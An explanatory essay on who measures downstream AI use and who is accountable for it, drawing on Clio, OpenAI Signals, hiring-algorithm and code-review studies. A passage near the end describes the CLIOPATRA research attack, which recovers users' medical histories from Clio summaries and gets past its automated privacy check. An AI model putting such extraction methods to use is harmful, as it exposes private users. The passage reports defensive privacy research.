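# Who should measure how AI systems are used, and who is accountable for it

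## What does measuring downstream use involve, and who takes part?

Downstream use is what people and organisations do with an AI system after its developer, the company or group that trained the model, has released it. Measuring it means collecting records or observations of that use to work out how many people use a system, for what tasks and with what results. Tests before release cannot answer these questions. Stein and Dunlop (2024) point out in *Safe beyond sale* that testing a model with exam questions cannot really assess harm to society at large, and that nobody can anticipate many of the uses people will find.

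No complete list exists even of the organisations involved. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) identified a network of about 9,700 organisations, starting from 36 model providers and using over 13,000 documents from the public record between November 2022 and October 2026. They warn that public documents omit private deals. A mid-sized employer that buys hiring software would probably not appear in the network.

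### One request and the companies it passes through

In a made-up example, a software company (the seller) builds a product that uses a developer's language model to rank job applicants by their CVs, and sells it to 40 employers. A recruiter at one of them uploads 200 CVs for a warehouse supervisor vacancy. The seller's software adds standing instructions, called a system prompt, and sends all the text to the host, the company that runs the model on its servers. It does this through an API, a channel that lets one company's program call another's. The host may be the developer or a cloud company. It returns a ranking and may keep a copy of the input and output. The recruiter reads the top twenty CVs and invites six people.

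The seller and the employer are both deployers here, because the seller uses the model in a product and the employer uses it in its own work. Anyone who must assign the role to a single party has to choose between them. Under the coding rules of *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents, an employer that runs a system on other people is the deployer. Legal definitions set their own boundaries. The applicants take no part in the exchange and may not know that it happened. The companies also do not know everything the others contributed. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of system prompts, notes that each organisation along the way can add instructions that deployers and users often don't know about.

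One company can hold several of these roles, and the combination determines who receives the records. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives examples from that year. OpenAI developed the model behind ChatGPT, hosted it and offered the application, so it received all the records. Duolingo Max, a language-learning application, used OpenAI's GPT-4, and both Duolingo and the model's host received users' data. The French developer Mistral made Mistral Large available on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where Microsoft was the host.

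Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a company or individual can run one on their own hardware without sending data to an outside host. Stein and colleagues expect usage data to be hard to collect at scale in such cases because the hosts are small and scattered. If the deployer rents cloud servers to run the model, Stein and colleagues still count the cloud provider as a host that receives and processes the data.

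A company that receives data is not necessarily free to read it. Application makers and their users often expect privacy from the host, though the host may still process the data anonymously for safety monitoring or commercial reasons.

### Three kinds of information

Stein and colleagues sort the information about a released system into three kinds. The first, model integration and usage information, covers which application makers build which models into their products, in which industries and regions, and how much they use them. Hosts usually supply this information, but it can also be collected without them. The US Census Bureau, for example, asks businesses whether they use AI.

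Application usage information covers what happens inside a product, including what task a request served, whether the system had tools such as a web browser, and what people typed. Application developers usually supply this from logs, user feedback or field tests. Impact and incident information covers effects on people and society, along with adverse events and near-misses. Stein and colleagues think observation, for instance through surveys of the people affected, employment figures or incident reports, usually serves better here than company records. Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) used the same three categories.

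For the CV product, the number of requests the seller sends to the host belongs to the first kind, whether recruiters ever open a CV below twentieth place belongs to the second, and whether a qualified applicant stays out of work belongs to the third. The three kinds are not entirely distinct. Stein and colleagues class refused requests and closed accounts as impacts and incidents, which outsiders are supposed to observe best, but only the company that refused the requests and closed the accounts can count them.

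One kind of record can't replace another. A host may know that recruitment software sends it a million requests a month without knowing whether anyone lost a job because of them. Someone has to join the records to connect use with harm, and Stein and colleagues want governments to lead that work.

### Four activities that go by the name of monitoring

A survey of use measures what is typical, such as the share of requests that concern hiring. It requires a representative sample of users but seldom needs users' names. Companies monitor for misuse to find and stop something rare, so they must be able to trace a request to an account. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes between these purposes, describing user monitoring as a way to identify acutely harmful uses and intervene, and the tracing of usage patterns as a way to give researchers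 insight into impacts and risks.

A company that closes 500 accounts for misuse has counted only the misuse it detected, and the true amount may be far higher. Stein and colleagues add that requiring companies to report such figures may give them a reason to detect less.

An auditor checks a company's claims or practices against a standard and gives an opinion. One such standard for hiring tools is the American "four-fifths rule". Under this rule, a selection process may draw scrutiny if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. An auditor can compute that ratio for the CV product without learning how recruiters use the list.

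An incident investigation starts from one harm and works back to its causes. The investigator needs the particular prompt, the version of the model, the ranking and what the recruiter did with it. Averages over a million requests are of little help. The investigator also has to find out that the harm happened, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes two routes for this. Developers and deployers monitor their own systems through operational data. Public incident databases and market-surveillance bodies draw on media reports and disclosures from across the industry, so they pick up incidents that the companies' own monitoring may miss.

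### Accountability, responsibility and liability

A company can do all four of these things without being accountable to anyone. The usual definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by the public administration scholar Bovens (2007), which describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences as a result.

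The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. It need not impose consequences itself, since an ombudsman can expose a failure and leave the consequences to parliament. But consequences must be possible, so Bovens does not accept openness as a substitute for accountability. A developer that publishes usage statistics on its website informs the public, but nobody in particular can question it, and it can leave out whatever it likes. A voluntary audit may qualify, because an actor can take on the obligation itself, provided that the auditor can ask questions and that the auditor's opinion can lead to consequences.

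Responsibility here means having in fact done or controlled something. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) applies the actor-and-forum idea to AI companies and argues that the parties factually responsible for a part of a system should be the ones who account for it. Responsibility and accountability don't always fall on the same party. For example, a developer's training choices may affect how the model ranks a CV with a two-year gap, and the developer may never have to explain those choices to anyone.

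Legal liability is narrower than accountability. A party is liable when the law can make it pay compensation or bear a penalty, which is one of several consequences it may face. For example, a seller might have to justify its product to a regulator without owing anyone money.

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) treats accountability as a forward-looking duty with possible backward-looking consequences. A party that may have to account for a ranking must therefore keep records before anything goes wrong.

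Bovens wrote about public bodies, where so many officials handle a decision that an outsider cannot tell who contributed what. He calls this the problem of many hands. One remedy he describes is to hold the organisation as a whole to account, without asking which official did what. That works less well for the CV product, because the people involved work for different companies.

### The accountability horizon

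Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a party cannot see along the chain. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but it may know nothing about connections further along. The host of the CV product knows the seller and might be able to name some of the employers, but it sees the applicants only as text in a prompt.

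*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same idea as a graph, in which each component is a point and an arrow runs from it to whatever its users build from it. Each party knows the components up to *m* steps behind its own. In one example, a program that reads text from scanned pages feeds a text extraction tool, which feeds a predictor of candidate quality, which feeds a hiring tool. If *m* is 1, the maker of the hiring tool knows the predictor but has no way of knowing if the scanning program, three steps back, misreads accented names, for example.

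Developers don't know the settings in which others use their models, and deployers don't know how developers trained and tested those models. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no party knows enough about both to assess the risks reliably. They estimate that identity checks on customers and technical monitoring for misuse would help, but only for a step or two along the supply chain. They base their argument on how companies buy and sell cloud services and did not measure how far along the chain particular firms can see, so some sellers may well see further.

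Secrecy may be an obstacle as well as distance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that companies in the chain keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality. Some risks also arise only when several companies' components work together, so no company could have warned the others beforehand.

### What the 40 employers cannot see

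Suppose one woman applies to 15 of the 40 employers and comes near the bottom of the ranking each time. Each employer sees one weak candidate. The host sees 15 texts among millions and has no reason to connect them, so neither the employers nor the host learns that she is being rejected everywhere she applies.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the records of pymetrics, a vendor whose algorithms recommended or rejected applicants based on online games they played. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Among applicants who tried for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. Among those who tried for four, 10% were recommended for none, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). The algorithms rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if the decisions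 were independent, roughly 3% of applicants for four positions would be rejected from all of them (0.418 to the fourth power, ignoring differences between positions).

Part of the excess might come from people applying for jobs that did not suit them. To test this, Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every pymetrics model. Each applicant would have received at least one recommendation, but some would still have been rejected every time if they had applied more widely but not everywhere.

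Studies of a single employer cannot detect this pattern. The seller, pymetrics, could have detected it because it gave every applicant a unique identifier, which linked that person's applications across employers. Whether the seller of the CV product could do the same would depend on its contracts and on whether it keeps identifiers.

Even with access to the records, researchers can reach different results depending on how they analyse them. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier pooled all applications and found no group difference that would prompt scrutiny under the American rule. Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, as US guidelines do, and found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten of the positions with enough data. Only 40% of applicants had stated their race. The records also contain recommendations but no hiring decisions, so even the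 seller's broad data don't show who got the job.

The table gives each party's ordinary view of the CV product, before any law, contract or special agreement widens it.

| Party | Integration and model usage | Application usage | Impacts and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, if another company hosts | Whatever the host passes on | Little or nothing | Public reports and complaints |
| Host (often the developer) | Volume of the seller's requests | Prompts and rankings, but not what recruiters do next | Refused requests and closed accounts; no hiring outcomes |
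| Seller (deployer) | Its own 40 customers and their volume | Rankings for all 40 employers; repeat applicants only if it keeps identifiers | Customers' complaints; hires only if employers share them |
| Employer (deployer) | Its own purchase | How its own recruiters use the list | Its own interviews, hires and complaints |
| Applicant | Nothing | Usually nothing | Their own rejections |
| Auditor | What the client opens to it | What the client opens to it | Outcomes within the scope of the audit |
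| Independent researcher | Public sources and surveys | Records from volunteers or a willing company | Surveys of applicants, public incident reports |
| Industry body | What members agree to pool | What members agree to pool | Incidents that members report |
| Public authority | Business surveys | What companies hand over | Employment statistics, complaints, incident reports |

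## What can model developers see of how their systems are used?

A developer that hosts its own model receives every request sent to the model through its own service. The host of the model behind the CV product handles requests from the product's seller, from rival hiring tools and from many businesses that have nothing to do with hiring. Such a host often also runs a chat application for the public. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT.

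The developer can apply one method to all of this traffic. If 50 deployers each counted how often people used their products to screen job applicants, they would probably define screening differently, and nobody could add up the results. A developer can also compare accounts. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives an example in *Clio* (2024). In late September 2024, its staff found a network of automated accounts that produced spam to influence search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but staff found the network because its accounts used similar prompts.

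For a long time, developers published little of what they could see. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), the research paper behind that announcement, gives four reasons. People type private and confidential things into chatbots. Reading conversations can distress reviewers. Usage figures would give competitors information about a company's customers. And users send millions of messages a day, far more than any staff could read. The Clio system addresses the problems with human reading by having a language model read the conversations. This also helps with privacy, but it doesn't address the concern about competitors.

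### How Clio works

Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026. It processes a sample of conversations in five steps:

1. A model extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as its topic or the task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information. Ordinary software counts simpler things, such as the number of turns.
2. Software turns each short description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the descriptions into clusters, putting each one with the nearest cluster centre.
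3. The system discards any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model looks at samples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information.

The system then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad topics down to thousands of narrow ones. If several hundred recruiters pasted CVs into Claude's chat application, an analyst might see a cluster called "Rank and compare job applicants" and its share of all conversations, but would not see any of the CVs. Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a person, a small group or a small organisation, such as a business with 15 staff.

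The method is cheap. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a million would cost about $490 if the cost rose in proportion.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations, which they generated in several languages from a list of topics. Each conversation started from a category, so each had a right answer. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, against 5% for random guessing. Real conversations can change subject, and some belong in two categories or none, so accuracy on real traffic may well be lower.

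A privacy test followed 5,000 real conversations through the process and measured how much private information remained after each step. It found none in the final clusters. Nobody tried to extract information, so the test covered only accidental leaks.

The results also depend on how an analyst words the questions that the model answers about each conversation, such as what type of guidance the person wants. Anthropic (2026), reporting on a pilot that let outside researchers use the tool, warns that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories. Such mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind a category. Anthropic's own staff revise their questions over several weeks.

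### What the usage studies have found

The first large study with Clio covered 1 million conversations on Claude.ai. Web and mobile app development made up over 10% of them, teaching and learning more than 7%, and business strategy and operations nearly 6%.

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, drew on 1.5 million conversations when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, according to OpenAI. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that practical guidance accounted for 28.3% of use, writing for 28.1% and looking for information for 21.3%. DESIblitz, a news site, reports that more than 70% of use was unrelated to work. According to OpenAI (2026), the balance between work and other use on consumer accounts still followed past trends in early 2026.

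OpenAI has since turned this kind of study into a regular series called Signals. *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. As with Clio, models read the messages, but OpenAI fixes the categories in advance and uses a model to assign each message to one. For example, a message counts as "asking" if the user wants information or advice, "doing" if the user wants ChatGPT to produce something, and "expressing" if neither applies.

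In August 2026 OpenAI reported that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside work. This figure compares two settings and could have been the same for years, although the title OpenAI published it under, *From asking to doing*, suggests a change over time.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), another Signals release, needs similar care. It followed a 0.1% sample of people who opened accounts between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. Daily messages could have fallen if people had lost interest, but the task count could only stay level or rise because OpenAI counted every task a person had ever tried.

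Microsoft's data show less change among individual users than OpenAI's. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of the company's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. Users as a group moved towards more complex tasks, but individuals mostly kept their habits, and the complexity of a person's messages rose by only 6–10%. Changes across the whole user base were about three times as large as changes within individuals, because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. Hicke and Tomlinson measured different things from OpenAI, in a different product and an earlier year, so both results may be right. Still, a shift towards harder tasks in a developer's totals does not necessarily mean that people are learning to use the system better.

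Many people now give Claude a long task and leave it to work, through Claude Code, a tool for programmers, or Cowork, which handles other long tasks. Chat transcripts therefore capture less of what people do, so the most recent Anthropic Economic Index, from June 2026, classified what each session produced (Anthropic, 2026). In chat and Cowork, 93% of conversations yielded some identifiable output, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). A typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

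Anthropic also began to sample conversations every day. The previous edition, Anthropic (2026), used one week in February, which risked missing changes in use over time. In the new data, the share of personal conversations rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May. The February sample included a weekend, so it could account for the weekly pattern, but it could not capture the rise in tax questions.

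### Asking users directly

Usage records show what people typed but seldom who they are. Anthropic matches each task to the occupation that usually performs it and describes use in terms of those occupations, which can differ widely from users' actual jobs. Managers made up 23% of respondents to its own survey, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers may use Claude for tasks other than management. A study that relied on the records alone would count those sessions under other jobs.

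Anthropic launched a survey in April 2026 and linked the answers to respondents' usage data. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person and dropped anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people. Of these, 86% said AI made them faster, and 10% thought they would likely lose their own job within a year. People who handed whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects than people who worked through tasks with it.

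Only a party with both the records and the survey can produce a result like this last one. The result doesn't show that delegating work improves anyone's prospects, because enthusiasts may simply delegate more. Anthropic checked whether the length of time people had used Claude explained the pattern and found that it made little difference, but says it can't rule out the explanation entirely.

The sample is a larger problem for anyone studying workers in general. About 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. The survey also missed people who had tried Claude and given up, and people whose employers had replaced some of their work with it. The same limit applies to the interviews Anthropic held with 81,000 Claude users in December 2025. Those users reported large productivity gains, but some also worried about losing their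 jobs, especially those early in their careers.

Developers can survey people who aren't their customers. In August 2026 Anthropic asked nearly 11,000 US adults what they expected AI to do to the economy. The average respondent predicted a large rise in productivity and serious disruption for workers in the most affected fields, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). Those answers are expectations, so they don't show how many respondents had been turned down by an automated hiring tool.

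### Looking for misuse

Anthropic promises that when it uses Clio for research, its employees get no access to raw conversations through the tool. To enforce the company's usage rules, however, members of the Trust and Safety team can start from a suspicious cluster and review individual accounts. Anthropic said in 2024 that it did not use Clio's output to punish accounts automatically.

Anthropic compared Clio with its existing classifiers, programs that flag harmful conversations one at a time. The strength of their flags for each cluster had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The disagreements revealed some of the classifiers' mistakes. When users asked for translations, the classifiers sometimes missed harmful content that Clio caught. The classifiers also flagged job seekers who wanted advice on their own CVs, because the text contained personal information.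 But a correlation between two of the company's own systems can't show how much misuse both miss.

The public sees the results of this work mostly through case reports. In September 2026, Anthropic published a 154-page report on cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026). The report has seven categories: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, weapons development, biological misuse, fraud, and "illicit distillation", which means training a rival model on Claude's output without permission.

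Outsiders could hardly have assembled such a collection, since much of the evidence is in private accounts. The collection can prove that a type of misuse happens but, like a count of closed accounts, it can't show how common that misuse is. The categories also reflect Anthropic's position. They include illicit distillation, which directly damages its business, but none of the seven would cover a hiring tool that ranks people unfairly, even if it affected more people than some of the cases in the report.

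### What a developer would miss about the CV product

The argument for the developer as measurer assumed that it studies all of its traffic. The published studies cover much less than that.

| Study | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues, first Clio study | 1 million conversations on free and Pro accounts at Claude.ai | Business customers, including everyone who uses the API |
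| OpenAI, Signals individual data | Monthly samples of messages from accounts that individuals usually manage | Enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool |
| Anthropic, Economic Index, June 2026 | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code and API requests sent directly to Anthropic | API requests that go through another host |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | Bing Copilot conversations in an English-language interface, 2024 | Microsoft's other AI products |

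The CV product sends its requests through the API, so three of these four studies would have missed it. OpenAI accepts that its data on individual users probably understate business and technical use, and it publishes separate figures for organisations. No developer's study includes its rivals' traffic, and people use Claude and ChatGPT differently. A reader who saw only Anthropic's first figures might have thought that programming dominated chatbot use.

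Even a study of API traffic could miss the CV product, because all 40 employers reach the host through one customer, the seller. If the seller's requests formed their own cluster, Clio would remove it for having too few accounts, even though it might concern hundreds of thousands of applicants. Clio would keep the cluster only if other companies sent similar requests. This rule protects small businesses' secrets, but it can also hide a large product whose requests come from only a few accounts.

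The host also sees little of the context behind a request. It can't tell from a batch of CVs whether the vacancy is real or a software seller is testing its product, or whether someone else interviews the rejected candidates anyway. A person chatting with an assistant may explain why they want something, but a program that sends requests automatically doesn't need to include a reason.

The results of use are harder still for developers to see. Anthropic acknowledges that the economic impact of its models will eventually show in figures such as employment and productivity as much as in its own records. Hicke and Tomlinson tried to measure only whether the user's task was complete by the end of the conversation. They had a language model judge this and asked two people to check a sample. The two people agreed with each other on only 62% of conversations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25 (0 means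 no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement). The model's kappa was 0.29 with one person and 0.12 with the other. The sample contained an unusual number of difficult cases, and Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that on ordinary traffic one person would accept 72% of the model's labels and the other 81%. Many conversations that the model labelled incomplete had no real task, such as one in which the user wrote only "Hi". When it is this hard to tell from a full transcript whether a chatbot finished a task, the transcript can hardly show whether a ranking led an employer to reject the right people.

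Developers also choose what to study, and Anthropic concedes that the studies they publish often answer their own questions. Its Economic Index sorts conversations by occupation, output and how much the user delegates, which are sensible categories for an economist. An employment lawyer would want to know how often Claude recommends rejecting someone, and on what grounds. Anthropic could probably work that out from its data, at least roughly, but nobody outside the company can make it do so.

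Finally, developers usually use their own models to judge conversations. In the January edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) describes asking Claude about transcripts of its conversations, including how successful Claude had been. A model may share blind spots with the model it assesses, and if both misunderstand the same request, the developer will record a failure as a success. Developers can reduce this risk by having people check samples, as Hicke and Tomlinson did, but stricter privacy rules allow people to read fewer conversations.

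### How much developers disclose

These studies come from a few companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers more. It scores companies on 100 indicators, each based on whether the company has disclosed a particular fact about its main model. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average score of 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

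IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Usage data, models' impact on the economy, training data and computing power were among the most opaque topics. For many of these topics, Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve transparency.

The fall from 2024 is partly due to changes in method. In 2025, Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators, added new companies, and collected the information themselves for six companies that did not submit a report. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index measures effort in reporting as well as openness. Some of the decline is real, since Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing facts they once published. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's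 by 14, and Anthropic's by 5.

The scores were final before October 2025, so they don't reflect OpenAI's Signals, whose first release included data up to December of that year. Scores for usage disclosure might rise in a new edition. Scores for impact would probably change less, because Signals, like the other studies based on conversations, describes what people ask for rather than the effects of that use.

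A company with a low score may be keeping its results from competitors, or it may never have measured anything, and the score doesn't show which. The difference matters for accountability because a regulator can demand existing records but can do little if the company never made any.

### Can published summaries expose a user?

Developers often give privacy as a reason for publishing only summaries, so it matters whether the summaries are private. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested this by attacking a local copy of Clio rather than Anthropic's live system. The attack targeted artificial medical chats mixed with real conversations from a public collection. An attacker who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom could recover the medical history in up to 65% of the targeted chats. When the attacker claimed to have found a diagnosis, it was almost always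 correct (precision was nearly 100%).

The attack also got past the final automated privacy check, which missed major leaks. When Annamalai and colleagues increased the total number of chats to as many as 100,000, the attack's precision held but fewer chats were vulnerable. Anthropic handles far more conversations than that, so the study shows a weakness in the design but not how often an attack on the real service would succeed.

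Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publication. The company questioned how practical the attack would be but acknowledged the overall risk. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on who can use Clio. The researchers doubt this will be enough, because filters always miss something and attackers can adapt to them.

In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of a privacy audit in which Imperial College London could not identify any user from the data in the outside researchers' pilot. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed a less capable attacker than theirs. They seem to be right. The audit excluded the stronger attacker as impractical, so its results aren't evidence that the system would withstand one. It remains unclear whether the attack is practical at Anthropic's scale.

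Some systems offer a mathematical guarantee in place of a series of filters. Annamalai and colleagues name one, Urania, that produces insights from chats in this way. OpenAI does something comparable for the Signals statistics, using a technique called differential privacy. The idea is to add random noise to the counts, so that the published result would look much the same whether or not any particular message was in the data. Formally, for any set of possible results,

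P(result with the message) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the message) + δ

where ε sets the strength of the protection and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. In the documentation for the first release, OpenAI sets ε at 2, and e² is about 7.4. Suppose an observer believes there is a 1% chance that a certain message is in the data. Ignoring δ, the published statistics can raise that to about 7% at most, whatever else the observer knows and however clever the attack.

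The amount of noise depends on how much one message can alter the results. In the first release, a message could appear in at most 21 of the tabulations, with a weight of no more than 1.5 in each. OpenAI therefore scaled the noise to cover a maximum combined effect of √(21 × 1.5²), or about 6.87. The guarantee applies to single messages, so someone who sent 300 messages about the same illness has weaker protection for the fact that they are ill. It also covers only what OpenAI publishes, not what the company itself can read.

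Anthropic could not simply copy OpenAI's privacy guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to Clio because it produces written descriptions, and it is easier to add noise to a number than to a sentence. OpenAI can give its guarantee because it decides on the categories first and then counts. This means Signals can't discover uses that nobody thought to list, and finding those was the main reason for building Clio.

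Both approaches also lose rare uses. Clio deletes small clusters, and OpenAI groups uncommon work activities under "other". This matters little for a survey of typical use, but it can hide serious misuse, which is usually rare. To find that misuse, a developer has to go back to individual accounts, where the filters and noise no longer protect users.

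## What can deployers measure that developers cannot, and who should keep the records?

An employer that uses the CV product knows what the job requires, whom its recruiters invited and, months later, who did the job well. The host receives none of this information. The employer can also run experiments by changing how its staff work, which nobody can do by reading logs.

When a recruiter uploads 200 CVs, reads the top 20 in the ranking and invites six people, her employer could ask her to read 20 more, picked at random from the other 180. If she would have invited two of those, the best estimate is that 18 of the 180 were worth inviting, three times as many as she invited. The check might take an hour. Stored prompts could not replace it, however many there were, because the answer depends on a judgement she makes only when she reads the CVs.

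Testing whether the ranking predicts good work is harder. An employer sees how the people it hires perform, but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Only the employer could find out, by hiring some applicants the software ranked low, and few employers would want to do that.

### What happens to the output

Software companies keep unusually full records of what happens to AI output. A programmer proposes a change to a shared program in a "pull request". Colleagues comment on it, and someone accepts ("merges") it. If the change causes trouble, another pull request can undo ("revert") it.

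*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at one company where management had demanded that they double their output, a "2x mandate". Pull requests rose to 2.09 times their baseline, while merge and revert rates stayed roughly flat. Judging by those figures alone, the company appeared to have doubled its output without losing quality.

The company's records also show who checked the work. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. He and colleagues warn that the merge rate is a poor measure of quality here because the review process had changed. They also estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold at the level of AI use in April 2026, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The smaller rise in reverts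 may not mean that the code had fewer faults, because someone has to notice a fault before anyone reverts it, and people were reviewing a smaller share of pull requests.

The AI-written changes that people did review took more work to review. Their median length was 66 lines, compared with 41 lines for other changes. After the mandate, they drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

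A host's logs would have shown more coding requests and probably much of the code, but not whether a person reviewed that code, or whether the company merged it or later removed it. If the company had bought its automated reviewer from a different developer, the coding model's host might not have known the reviewer existed.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work through to what programmers released to users. According to a summary that MIT Sloan published in September 2026, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If both figures held for the same team, it would be doing about 2.2 times as much coding for each release as before (2.8 divided by 1.3). Part of that gap may be harmless, since a release can contain more than it used to. But a developer that measured its model's usefulness by the code people wrote with it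 would report a gain close to 180%, while the people who use the software would notice one closer to 30%.

Neither study measures the final benefit. A merged change may be useless, and the mandate gave staff a reason to submit pull requests whether or not anyone needed them. But both studies come much closer to measuring that benefit than a count of prompts would.

### Why deployers often measure badly

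The employer that found two good candidates among 20 would have trouble acting on the result, because with a sample that small, the ranking could plausibly have hidden anywhere from 3 to 55 good candidates (the 95% confidence interval). The employer would have to repeat the check for many vacancies, and a company that hires one warehouse supervisor a year may never collect enough data. The seller could combine results from all 40 employers, but only if they agreed to run the same check and share their results.

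A single deployer also can't tell whether its experience is typical. At He and colleagues' company, human review fell sharply. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared pull requests across 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the requests that showed no trace of AI, and that share held steady over the period. The rate for AI-written requests was typically lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may have produced most of it. A manager with only one company's figures could not have known whether AI, the mandate or a handful of people had caused the fall.

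The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has collected similar complaints from people who monitor AI systems. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed the literature. Airia's *NIST AI 800-4* (2026), a software vendor's summary, reports that the workshops drew over 200 experts from universities, companies and more than ten federal agencies, and that the review covered 87 papers. The findings appeared in March 2026 in Rao, Keller and colleagues' *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (2026). Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on how to monitor a system after release, so even specialists seem to lack an agreed method. The findings cover the problems experts face but not how many deployers do any monitoring.

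ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* lists visibility as one of the gaps, alongside missing standards and poor data sharing. A summary by the consultancy Iason lists others, including the cost of monitoring, a shortage of skilled staff, logs scattered across several systems and the difficulty of collecting "ground truth", the correct answers used to judge a system's output. All of these would affect the CV product. The ranking is in the seller's software, the interview notes are in a recruiter's files and the hiring decision is in the payroll system. A warehouse company probably employs nobody who could combine the three and analyse the result.

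A deployer may also fail to notice that the system has changed. If the host replaces the model with a newer version, the ranking can change overnight while the recruiter's screen looks the same. The employer might see a different mix of candidates and attribute it to the time of year.

Iason also mentions misaligned incentives, which may be the hardest obstacle to remove. An employer buys the CV product to save recruiters' time, and checking it takes up some of the time saved. A bad result would embarrass the manager who chose the product and could help a rejected applicant who complains. The employer may assume that the seller tested the ranking before the sale, while the seller leaves the results to employers because they make the hiring decisions. In He and colleagues' case, managers who had demanded twice the output had good reason to be pleased with a figure of 2.09 and not to investigate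 further.

So the deployer can measure the most important things but often has the least reason to. A deployer that would rather not look at the records may also prefer not to have them, and this affects who should keep them.

### The 2026 dispute over prompts and responses

Only deployers have records of results, but prompts and responses pass through the host first, and the host can keep or discard them. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Approved customers can have zero data retention instead, but they then become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

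Companies that handle medical, legal or financial records often want this arrangement. It also limits what the developer can measure, since a tool like Clio can't summarise conversations that the host has already deleted.

Anthropic ended the arrangement for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires the host to keep prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. When customers use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the data stays with the cloud company. Nothing changed for consumer accounts because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

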